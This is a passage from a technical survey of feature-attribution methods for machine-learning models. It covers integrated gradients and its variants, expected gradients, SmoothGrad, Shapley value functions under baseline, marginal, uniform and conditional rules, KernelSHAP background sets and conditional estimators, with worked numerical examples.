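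Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, connect Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients. Their method takes the features in a random order, moves them $m$ at a time along a straight line, and averages over many orders. A step size of $m = 1$ gives Baseline Shapley, and $m = d$, which moves all the features together, gives integrated gradients. They prove that every step size satisfies the same eight axioms, including completeness, symmetry and zero credit for features the model ignores, so those axioms give no reason to prefer one method over the other. In their tests on image classifiers, even large steps gave maps very similar to a sampled estimate of Baseline Shapley, with a small fraction of the computation.

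The original argument for the straight line was that no other single path always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They supply four new sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results assume that a baseline has already been chosen and concern only how to divide the credit.

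### Unrealistic inputs between realistic ends

The images on a straight line between two ordinary photographs are blends that look like double exposures. In the two-feature data from the first section, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the most common cases, but every point between them is impossible because the features are binary. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that the path between two possible states of a physical system may also cross states with no physical meaning.

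Realistic images do not form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line between any two of its points, so the path from the baseline to the input can pass through unrealistic images. Training gives us no particular reason to expect the network to behave sensibly on these images, yet its gradients there count as much as those at the input itself.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolated the effect with a function of two variables. They moved a small bump in the function around a circle and recorded the attributions at a fixed input that the bump never came near. The integrated-gradients scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line between the baseline and the input. The researchers call such effects "shadows".

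Their own method, Reveal-IG, replaces the path of single inputs with a path of distributions. For a photograph, it starts with pure random noise and gradually shifts and narrows the noise around the real pixel values. At each stage, it averages the classifier's output over several random samples. A bump far from the input then has less influence, because the early stages average over a wide area.

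The shadows became weaker but did not disappear. On two ImageNet classifiers, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure reported. However, photographs with independent noise in every pixel are also unlike the training data, so the method reduces the influence of unfamiliar inputs but still relies on them.

### Expected gradients

One way to avoid relying on a single baseline is to average over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, take the baselines from the training data. If $p(b)$ is the distribution of the data, the average of the integrated-gradients scores is

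$$\phi_i = \int \left[(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right] p(b)\,db.$$

Computing this directly would take a full path for every baseline. But the inner integral is itself an average, over values of $\alpha$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two integrals combine into one expectation:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{b,\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

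For each sample, expected gradients picks a random training example as the baseline and a random point on the path from it to the input, then computes the gradient at that point. It multiplies each feature's gradient by the difference between the feature's values in the input and the baseline, and averages the results over many samples.

The product model shows what the averaging does. With the four cases in the two-feature data as baselines, the input (1, 1) gets these scores:

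| Baseline | Probability | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The scores add up to 0.6, not 1, because completeness now means that they sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines, which is 0.4 for the product model.

Averaging largely removes the zero-credit problem, because a pixel that matches one training image will differ from others, but it converges more slowly. The error of a random sample typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many gradients. With evenly spaced points on one smooth path, twice as many are enough. On ImageNet, Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients was further from satisfying completeness than integrated gradients with the same number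 of samples.

Slow convergence mattered less for the method's original purpose, which was to train networks whose attributions have desirable properties, such as smoothness across neighbouring pixels. Erion and colleagues found that one sample per training example at each step was enough, because the errors average out over training.

They also compared the two methods on 18 benchmarks, and expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17, mostly by about 3% or less. The benchmarks are variations on one test with synthetic data, so the reported significance level, which treats them as independent trials, overstates the evidence. Users of expected gradients also still have to choose a distribution of baselines, and sampling from all patients will give different scores than sampling only from healthy patients.

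### The link to SmoothGrad

*SmoothGrad* (2017) describes a method with a different aim, to make noisy attribution maps easier to read. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes the gradient for each copy, and averages the gradients. Sturmfels and colleagues show that this is close to expected gradients with noisy copies of the input as baselines.

Let $b = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. Then $x - b = -\varepsilon$, and the point at position $\alpha$ on the path is $x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon$. Each sample in expected gradients is therefore

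$$-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon\bigr)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input, each sample is

$$(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}.$$

SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient by the whole noisy pixel value, while expected gradients multiplies it by the noise alone, with the sign reversed. SmoothGrad also takes every gradient at the noisy image, the start of the path ($\alpha = 0$), while expected gradients takes them anywhere between the noisy image and the original.

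Sturmfels and colleagues suggest a possible reason why SmoothGrad maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can rely on one of them and ignore the rest. Adding independent noise to each pixel makes neighbours less similar, which may spread the credit across all of them.

SmoothGrad scores do not generally satisfy completeness. Expected gradients with noisy baselines does, but its scores add up to the difference between the output for the clean image and the average output for noisy copies. If the noise is too weak to affect the prediction, this total is close to zero.

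### Weighting the baselines, the path and the gradients

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is meant to produce cleaner or more stable attribution maps, but the user still has to supply one or more baselines.

Weighted integrated gradients, which Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, gives more weight to baselines that seem to work well for a particular image:

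1. Compute an integrated-gradients map from each candidate baseline.
2. Mask pixels in the order given by each map, and count how many it takes to halve the class score.
3. Weight each map in inverse proportion to that count, and add the maps together.

If one map needs 1,000 masked pixels and another needs 4,000, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The experiments used six candidate baselines: black, white, two kinds of average colour, and two random images. The deletion score measures how quickly the output falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed. On seven networks, the weighting improved this score by 19% to 36% compared with equal weights, and improved overlap with the labelled object by 6% to 19%.

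The first result follows partly from the method's design, because the method selects baselines with a procedure much like the test. The overlap result is more independent, although a classifier may legitimately use pixels outside the object. The comparison was with equal weights on the same six baselines, not with baselines drawn from training data. The method took 3.45 seconds per image, against 0.60 for equal weights. The user no longer has to choose a single baseline, but must still choose the list of candidates and the colour of the mask.

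Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw the baselines from the path itself. They start with an ordinary baseline, pick random points between it and the input, and average the integrated-gradients scores from those points. A gradient at position $\alpha$ counts only if the random starting point lies before it, which happens with probability $\alpha$ when the points are uniform. The average therefore reduces to a single weighted integral:

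$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

A program can evaluate this with evenly spaced points, which takes as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients and avoids the slow convergence of random sampling. If the gradients contain independent random noise, the weighting also cuts the variance of the scores to a third. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed this on three small functions of three variables, but did not test the method on a trained network.

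The method lowers the variance, but it also shrinks the scores. For a linear model, the scores fall to 50% of their former size and the standard deviation of the noise falls to 58%, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the scores. The weighting helps if the useful gradients lie near the input, but in a saturated network they lie near the baseline, where the method gives them the least weight.

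Another approach changes how each step's credit is divided. In November 2026, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, proposed taking the change in output at each step and sharing it among the features with the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$. A larger $\tau$ makes the shares more equal, so small disturbances in the gradients matter less. Compared with the next-best method, attributions were about 47 times more stable under small changes to the image, and they matched the location of the object about 24% better. On tests of whether the pixel ranking reflects the model's behaviour, the average gain was only 0.44%.

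Some of that stability has a drawback. Because every weight is positive, the method no longer guarantees zero credit for a feature the model ignores. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradients are 1 and 0. With $\tau = 3$, the setting that Myana and colleagues found effective for several image networks, the scores are 0.58 and 0.42, although the model ignores the second feature. The size of this effect depends on the scale of the gradients. The experiments also used only a black baseline.

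### Changing the path

Spectral integrated gradients changes the order in which the image appears along the path, without modifying the gradients. For each colour channel, it treats the difference between the input and the baseline as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into simple patterns ordered by size. The path adds the largest patterns first, so broad shapes usually appear before fine texture. Completeness still holds, and the method takes only about 16% longer than standard integrated gradients.

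*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* evaluates the maps with DiffID, which combines two tests. The insertion test restores pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and measures the area under the model's confidence curve. The deletion test does the same while removing pixels. DiffID is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

The paper's comparison of three baselines, mentioned earlier, used this score and the network ResNet18. It also included guided integrated gradients, an earlier variant that at each step moves only the features with the smallest gradients:

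| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The spectral path is the least sensitive to the baseline, which is useful when there is no obvious choice. But its advantage over the straight line shrinks from 0.189 with a zero baseline to 0.010 with a blurred copy. The paper's main comparison uses a zero baseline for both paths, where standard integrated gradients does worst. Someone using the standard method could get most of the improvement by changing only the baseline, at least by this measure.

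Each of the three methods also does best with a different baseline, so a user has to choose the baseline and the path together. The advantage may not carry over to other kinds of data. In a pilot study on text, the spectral method came close to standard integrated gradients only when its settings made the path nearly straight.

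## Resampling withheld features from the data

The marginal rule replaces the single baseline with many real cases. It needs a set of $N$ complete rows, known as the background set, which usually comes from the training data. The value $v(S)$ for an input $x$ then takes four steps:

1. Take a row from the background set.
2. Overwrite its values for the features in $S$ with the values from $x$.
3. Run the classifier on this hybrid row.
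4. Do the same for every other background row, and average the outputs.

If $b^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th background row, the formula is

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\bigl(x_S, b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

The kept values have no influence on which rows fill the gaps, so the withheld features follow their marginal distribution.

For the two-feature example, ten background rows reproduce the proportions in the data: four of (1, 1), one of (1, 0), one of (0, 1) and four of (0, 0). The model returns the first feature. With nothing kept, five of the ten rows give an output of 1, so $v(\emptyset) = 0.5$. Keeping the first feature of the input (1, 1) puts a 1 in the first column of every row, so $v(\{1\}) = 1$. Keeping only the second feature changes a column that the model ignores, so $v(\{2\}) = 0.5$. The attributions are

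$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.$$

For the input (0, 0), $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$ are both 0 and the other two values stay at 0.5, so the attributions become (−0.5, 0). The first feature now gets the whole difference between the output of 0 and the average output of 0.5, whereas it got no credit with a zero baseline.

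### An average over many baselines

Each hybrid row is also the input that Baseline Shapley would use if that background row were the baseline. The marginal $v$ is therefore the average of $N$ baseline value functions $v_k$, one per row. Shapley values are weighted sums of the values of $v$, with weights that do not depend on $v$, so averaging before or after computing them gives the same result:

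$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\phi_i(v_k).$$

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves this for any distribution of reference inputs. In the example, the input (1, 1) gets the scores (0, 0) against each of the five background rows with $x_1 = 1$, and (1, 0) against each of the five with $x_1 = 0$. The average is (0.5, 0), as before.

A feature the model ignores gets zero credit whatever the background, because it gets zero from every row. As with expected gradients, averaging eases the zero-credit problem. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) found that dark pixels in a small photograph got little attribution with a black baseline, but a large share with 1,000 random training images as baselines.

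Averaging the scores over many baselines is different from using the average row as one baseline. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) gives the example $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's average output is 2, but its output for the average input is 1. The scores therefore add up to $f(x) - 2$ with the whole distribution as the background and to $f(x) - 1$ with the mean as the baseline.

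For a linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ the two approaches agree. Adding feature $i$ replaces its average contribution, $\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$, with its actual one, $\beta_i x_i$. The change is the same whichever features are already present, so every order gives

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]).$$

Correlations between features do not affect this score. The two-feature model is linear with coefficients 1 and 0, so the formula gives $1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.5$ for the first feature and 0 for the second.

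With nonlinear models, the average can hide large effects. Merrick and Taly explain a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. The hour of the day gets an average score of only 3 rentals, yet it has the largest score of any feature against more than 60% of the individual background rows. The hour raises the prediction compared with some rows and lowers it compared with others, and these effects nearly cancel, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the time of day hardly mattered.

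### Joint, separate and uniform draws

The marginal rule breaks only the link between the withheld values and the kept ones. The product of marginals and the uniform rule break more:

| Rule | Source of the withheld values | Link to kept values | Correlations among withheld values | Frequency of each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | One background row for all of them | Lost | Preserved | Preserved |
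| Product of marginals | A separate random row for each feature | Lost | Lost | Preserved |
| Uniform | Any value in the feature's range, all equally likely | Lost | Lost | Lost |

(Merrick and Taly call the product of marginals "joint-marginal", as does *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. It is easy to mistake for the marginal rule, which uses the joint distribution.)

Merrick and Taly compare the rules on a model for a removals company that recommends only applicants who are both male and good at lifting. In their invented data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. For a man who lifts well, the model outputs 1 and the attributions are:

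| Rule | Being male | Lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Product of marginals | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model treats the two features identically, but the marginal rule gives lifting nine times as much credit. Since 90% of the applicants are men, a random replacement for "male" is usually "male" again and changes nothing. Common values get little credit under this rule even when the model requires them. Anyone using these scores to check for sex discrimination could easily miss it.

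The uniform rule avoids this problem by ignoring how common each value is, but that can badly distort explanations on real data. Merrick and Taly also explain a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Over 90% of people in the data have no capital gains, including the person in question, but a uniform draw from the range of possible gains is almost never exactly zero. The average prediction over the background rises from 0.24 under the marginal rule to 0.82 under the uniform rule. The score for capital gains goes from −0.03 to −0.79, so nearly the whole explanation is the person's lack of capital gains, which most people in the data share.

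The choice between the marginal rule and the product of marginals seems to matter less. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared eight definitions of Shapley attributions on tabular data about financial and health risks, and the two rules ranked the features similarly. The study also collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Reviewers found explanations based on the product of marginals clearer than average and those based on the uniform rule more confusing, but no definition reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions.

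Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, arrive at uniform sampling by a different argument. They begin with functions simple enough for the right attribution to seem obvious and build up to whole models. With two features between 0 and 1, the simplest function equals 1 inside a rectangle, where $x_1$ is between $a$ and $b$ and $x_2$ is between $c$ and $d$, and 0 outside it. The first feature's score is $d - c$ if $x_1$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. They reason that if the rectangle covers nearly the whole range of $x_2$, the function's value depends mostly on $x_1$.

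A sum of many small rectangles, each multiplied by a constant, can approximate any continuous model. Adding up their scores and letting the rectangles shrink gives

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy,$$

which is $v(\{1\})$ under the uniform rule. Nothing subtracts $v(\emptyset)$, so a feature that the model ignores can get credit. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ at the input (1, 1), the scores are 1 and 0.5. Taimeskhanov and Garreau accept such results because they consider the usual axioms too restrictive.

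This derivation introduces the uniform distribution at its first step, where the score depends on the length of the rectangle's side. If the score depends instead on how much of the data falls within that side, the derivation gives the marginal rule. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also list starting points that lead to the marginal, product and conditional rules. Their argument makes the assumption behind each rule explicit but gives no strong reason to prefer the uniform rule.

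### KernelSHAP and the size of the background set

KernelSHAP is the regression method that Lundberg and Lee introduced for computing SHAP values for any model. The documentation of *kernelshap*, a package for the programming language R, describes the basic sampling procedure, which in outline is:

1. Draw a random subset $S$, using probabilities based on the Shapley weights.
2. Paste the kept values into every background row, run the model on all the hybrid rows, and average the outputs to get $v(S)$.
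3. Repeat for many subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ from which features are in $S$, with the constraint that its coefficients add up to $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$. The coefficients are the SHAP values.

With $M$ subsets and $N$ background rows, one explanation takes about $M \times N$ runs of the model. Eight features have 254 subsets besides the empty and full ones, and the R package uses them all. With its default of 200 background rows, that makes 50,800 runs.

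By default, the Python package SHAP uses 2,048 subsets plus two for every feature. InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* applies KernelSHAP to a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features and 455 background rows. At the default setting, each explanation would take 2,108 × 455, or about 959,000, runs of the classifier. The program warns that using this many rows may be slow and suggests a smaller background.

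Some ways of shrinking the background change the removal rule. For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests using a single reference value or summarising the data with k-means clustering. A single reference value turns the marginal rule back into Baseline Shapley. Cluster centres are based on group averages, so they may not match any real case. A random sample of rows avoids both problems. As Chen and colleagues point out, it gives the right answer on average, but any one sample may be off. The R package's documentation gives 50 to 500 rows as typical. For large backgrounds, SHAP also has a sampling method that extends the one by Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

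The R package reports standard errors for its SHAP values. By default, it keeps drawing subsets until the largest standard error is below 0.5% of the gap between the highest and lowest SHAP values. These errors reflect only the random choice of subsets, not the choice of background rows. With eight features or fewer, the package computes exact values for the background rows it is given, but another 200 rows would produce different values.

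Merrick and Taly use the averaging identity to measure the error from the background rows. They compute a feature's score against each row separately and take the standard deviation $s$ of those scores. The feature's 95% confidence interval is then its average score $\pm\,1.96\,s/\sqrt{N}$.

For the bicycle model, a background of 100 random rows gave the hour of the day a score of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. Using the whole test set narrowed the interval to 0.0 to 5.1. At the time, the official version of KernelSHAP displayed a warning if the background had more than 100 rows, which gave users some encouragement to stop at 100, too few here.

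The error is sometimes smaller. Hentschel computed attributions for a handwritten-digit classifier using 1,000 random backgrounds of 100 images each. The attributions varied by about 10% of their typical size, and about 92% of the ten most important pixels were the same for two backgrounds.

### Choosing the background population

Under the marginal rule, the scores add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output over the background. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes these scores as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" It adds that there may be no possible case with that average output, as in the two-feature example.

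Merrick and Taly prefer to ask why the model gave this output rather than the outputs it gave for a chosen group of cases. They argue that whoever wants the explanation should choose the group. For example, if a program grades an essay B+, a useful comparison is with essays that got an A−, not with every essay.

One test used a loan model that accepted the 15% of applications with the lowest predicted risk of default. The model rejected a high-income borrower with a predicted risk of 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Most of those applicants had also been rejected, so the comparison did not isolate what separates a rejection from an acceptance. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, the same three features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened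 accounts remained the main factor, with 0.10 in the first comparison and 0.11 in the second.

The choice of comparison group can change which features appear important. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a neural network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. His age and sex dominated the explanation when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, sex had no effect, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend grouping people by characteristics they cannot change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with their own group.

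In a test that masked features in order of importance, backgrounds chosen this way did much better than a background drawn from the general population. However, the test replaced masked features with the average values of older men, which favours attributions that use older men as the background. An all-male background also gives a man's sex zero credit, so it is useless for checking whether the model discriminates by sex.

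Hentschel proposes a standard background for the common question of why a prediction differs from the average. A random sample has roughly the right average output, but it mixes cases with predictions far above and far below it. Hentschel instead selects real cases that are individually close to the average:

1. Compute the model's average prediction over the training data.
2. Select a fixed number of rows, such as 100, whose predictions are closest to it.
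3. Shift this window of predictions up or down until the selected rows' own average is as close as possible to the overall average.

Every row in this background is a real case, unlike the neutral baseline of Izzo and colleagues, which is a single constructed input that may not resemble any real case. On the handwritten digits, the model's average output on the background was 0.16 from the neutral value on a standardised scale, compared with 0.27 for a random sample and 2.13 for a black image. The procedure always returns the same background for a given model and dataset.

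That makes the explanations repeatable, but so would fixing one random sample, and neither shows that the background is good. Selecting on the prediction also changes what counts as a normal feature value. In Hentschel's example $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, the rows with outputs near 2 tend to have above-average values of $x_2$, so a case with an average $x_2$ gets a negative score for that feature. The scores averaged 0.62 for $x_1$ and −0.56 for $x_2$ over a million cases, whereas using the full distribution as the background would give averages of zero. Some models, such as the two-feature one, have no neutral cases to select.

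Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, applies a similar idea of neutrality to each replacement value. If $x_i'$ replaces feature $i$ and $y$ is the label, the replacement should satisfy

$$p(y \mid x_i') = p(y),$$

so that seeing it reveals nothing about the label. Lu's example is the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classifies as negative. Random replacements usually misranked the words "plot" and "but", and replacements chosen to fit the context could do so too. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but "practice is fun but brief" got 51%. Restoring "plot" therefore appears to count strongly against the negative label, when much of the difference comes from the word "practice".

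Lu's condition is hard to meet. In the two-feature example, either value of the first feature determines the output, so neither is uninformative. Draws from the marginal distribution satisfy the condition only on average, since the mean of $p(y \mid x_i')$ over all replacements is $p(y)$. A value that meets the condition on its own may still be informative in combination with others, as Lu acknowledges. Lu's practical method avoids estimating $p(y)$ and reweights the samples by uncertainty. The evidence from the film review is also limited, because the "faithful" ranking of its words came from testing candidate rankings that language researchers proposed.

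### Hybrid rows that cannot exist

Whatever the background, pasting values from one case into another can produce a case that could not occur. Suppose a health model uses height, weight and body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. To compute the value of keeping only BMI, the marginal rule combines the input with a background row as follows:

| | Height | Weight | BMI |
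|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.80 m | 81 kg | 25 |
| Background row | 1.60 m | 51.2 kg | 20 |
| Hybrid row | 1.60 m | 51.2 kg | 25 |

The height and weight in the hybrid row give a BMI of 20, so no person could match the row. The product of marginals would produce more such rows, because it can also take height and weight from different people. Even when every feature is withheld, the product of marginals can create impossible rows, whereas the marginal rule then uses only unaltered background rows. Narrowing the background to people of similar build may help, because mixing their values produces less extreme rows. Hentschel's neutral background does not prevent the problem, as the paper makes clear.

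The classifier still returns an output for an impossible row, although its training may not have determined what that output should be. Janzing and colleagues defend using such rows on causal grounds, arguing that they represent interventions on the model's inputs, not on the person those inputs describe.

No woman in the removals company's data lifts well. For a man who does, keeping only the lifting feature and pasting it into a woman's row creates a woman who lifts well. A model that recommends all men and a model that recommends anyone who is male or lifts well give the same output for every applicant in the data. But for this man, the marginal attributions for being male and lifting well are (0.10, 0) under the first model and (0.05, 0.05) under the second. The difference comes entirely from the models' outputs for a woman who lifts well.

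## Sampling withheld features from their conditional distribution

The marginal rule can produce a row whose height and weight contradict its BMI. The conditional rule avoids this by taking the withheld values only from cases that share the kept ones. If the method keeps a BMI of 25, for example, the heights and weights come from people whose BMI is 25. The value function is the model's average output over such cases:

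$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,],$$

where $X$ is a random case from the data distribution.

In the two-feature example, this changes only $v(\{2\})$. The second feature equals 1 in 50% of cases and both features equal 1 in 40%, so among the cases with $x_2 = 1$, the first feature equals 1 in 0.4/0.5, or 80%. For the input (1, 1), $v(\{2\})$ is therefore 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the marginal rule. The other values stay at $v(\emptyset) = 0.5$ and $v(\{1\}) = 1$, and the attributions are

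$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.8) = 0.35, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.15.$$

The second feature gets credit even though the model doesn't use it, because its value makes a 1 in the first feature more likely. For the less typical input (1, 0), the second feature's value makes a 1 in the first less likely, and the scores become (0.65, −0.15). Researchers disagree about whether attributions should give credit to a feature the model doesn't use.

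The rule also gives the same attributions for the removals company's two models. The models differ only on women who lift well, and the data contain none, so the rule never runs either model on such a woman. For a man who lifts well, it attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting for both models.

### The argument from the laws of probability

A classifier's output is usually an estimate of the probability of a class, given all the features. Covert and colleagues propose reading $v(S)$ in the same way, as the probability of the class given only the kept features. The laws of probability then connect the two. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the classifier's estimate. The possible values of the withheld features exclude one another, so their probabilities add up:

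$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\; q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S).$$

The first factor in the sum is the classifier's output for a complete input, and the second is the conditional distribution of the withheld features, so the right-hand side is the conditional rule. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of inputs, no other way of extending the classifier to subsets obeys these laws. They prove the same for regression models that estimate an expected value.

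In the two-feature example, the model gives the class a probability of 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and 0 otherwise. Since 80% of the cases with $x_2 = 1$ also have $x_1 = 1$, the probability of the class given $x_2 = 1$ has to be 0.8. The marginal rule gives 0.5, which contradicts the data.

This argument applies only to someone who wants $v(S)$ to be a probability given partial information. The laws do not constrain the choice of someone asking how the output responds when certain inputs change.

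The proof also does not specify the distribution of inputs. The product of marginals obeys the same laws if all features are independent. The uniform rule obeys them if the features are also uniformly distributed, and a fixed baseline does if every input equals the baseline. The axioms select the conditional rule only once someone has decided to use the distribution of the real data, which is a natural choice.

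Covert and colleagues use the same framework to show when simpler rules approximate the conditional one. If the features are independent, as Lundberg and Lee assumed for SHAP, the conditional and marginal rules are the same. If the model is also linear, its average output equals its output for the average input, so a baseline of feature means gives the same values. Neither condition is likely to hold for the complex models that people most want to explain.

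### The information in each feature

The conditional rule also links attributions to information theory, provided that the model is optimal, meaning that it returns the true probability of the class given all the features. In that case $v(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$, the best possible prediction from the kept features alone. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log v(S) = \log p(y) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x_S)}{p(y)}.$$

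The last term is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much less surprising the class $y$ becomes to someone who learns $x_S$. For the input (1, 1), the first feature provides $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit and the second provides $\log_2(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.68$ bits. Averaged over all cases, the first feature still provides 1 bit, but the second provides only about 0.28 bits because it is sometimes misleading.

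Covert and colleagues acknowledge that real models are rarely optimal. A related result holds without assuming an optimal model, but it concerns how much information the features carry about the model's output rather than the true class.

### Running out of matching rows

Each subset $S$ of kept features has its own conditional distribution, so a model with ten features has 1,022 of them, not counting the empty and full subsets. The obvious way to estimate the model's expected output under one of these distributions is to average its outputs over the rows of the data that match $x$ exactly on the features in $S$.

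This works for two binary features, but matching rows soon run out. If binary features are independent and evenly split, each additional kept feature halves the number of matches. A dataset of 10,000 rows has about ten matches when ten features are kept, and on average less than one when 14 are kept. With continuous features, there may be no matches even when only one is kept. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, give the example of a bank customer with a credit score of 3.879 and an income of $112,643, whom no other customer is likely to match.

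Exact matching can give a wrong answer. Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = 10x_2$, the features are independent, and the data consist of 100 rows. The row being explained is (5, 1), with an output of 10, while the average output is about 0. No other row has $x_1 = 5$ or $x_2 = 1$, so keeping either feature selects only this row. Exact matching therefore gives $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 10$, and each feature gets a score of 5, although the first should get 0.

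If a row in the data shares no values with any other row, every non-empty subset of its features has the value $f(x)$, so all the features get equal scores regardless of the model.

Chen and colleagues thought the estimation problem was hard enough to need new methods or a systematic evaluation of existing ones. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) carried out such an evaluation for tabular data in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. Some of the estimators they compared sample values for the withheld features, and others predict the model's output directly from the kept features.

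### Estimators that draw samples

Like the marginal rule, the sampling estimators fill the gaps in $x$ and average the classifier's outputs, but they take the withheld values from a different source.

**Nearby rows.** Aas and colleagues relaxed exact matching so that similar rows also count. For a subset $S$, the method works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between $x$ and each training row on the kept features. The method uses a scaled Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of the features' spread and correlations.
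2. Turn each distance into a weight that falls as the distance grows. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly it falls.
3. Keep the rows with the largest weights until they hold a set share of the total, such as 95%.
4. Fill the gaps in $x$ from each of these rows in turn, and take the weighted average of the model's outputs.

A very wide bandwidth weights all rows equally, which gives the marginal rule, while a very narrow one approaches exact matching. When many features are kept, few rows are close to $x$, so the method still runs short of data, though exact matching does so with fewer kept features.

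**A Gaussian model.** Another approach is to assume that the features jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution. If $\mu$ is its mean and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, the withheld features given $x_S$ are also normal, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S \bar S}.$$

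If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9 and one is kept at a value of 2, the other has a conditional mean of 1.8 and a conditional variance of 0.19. A single estimate of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ gives the conditional distribution for every subset, so this method needs little data.

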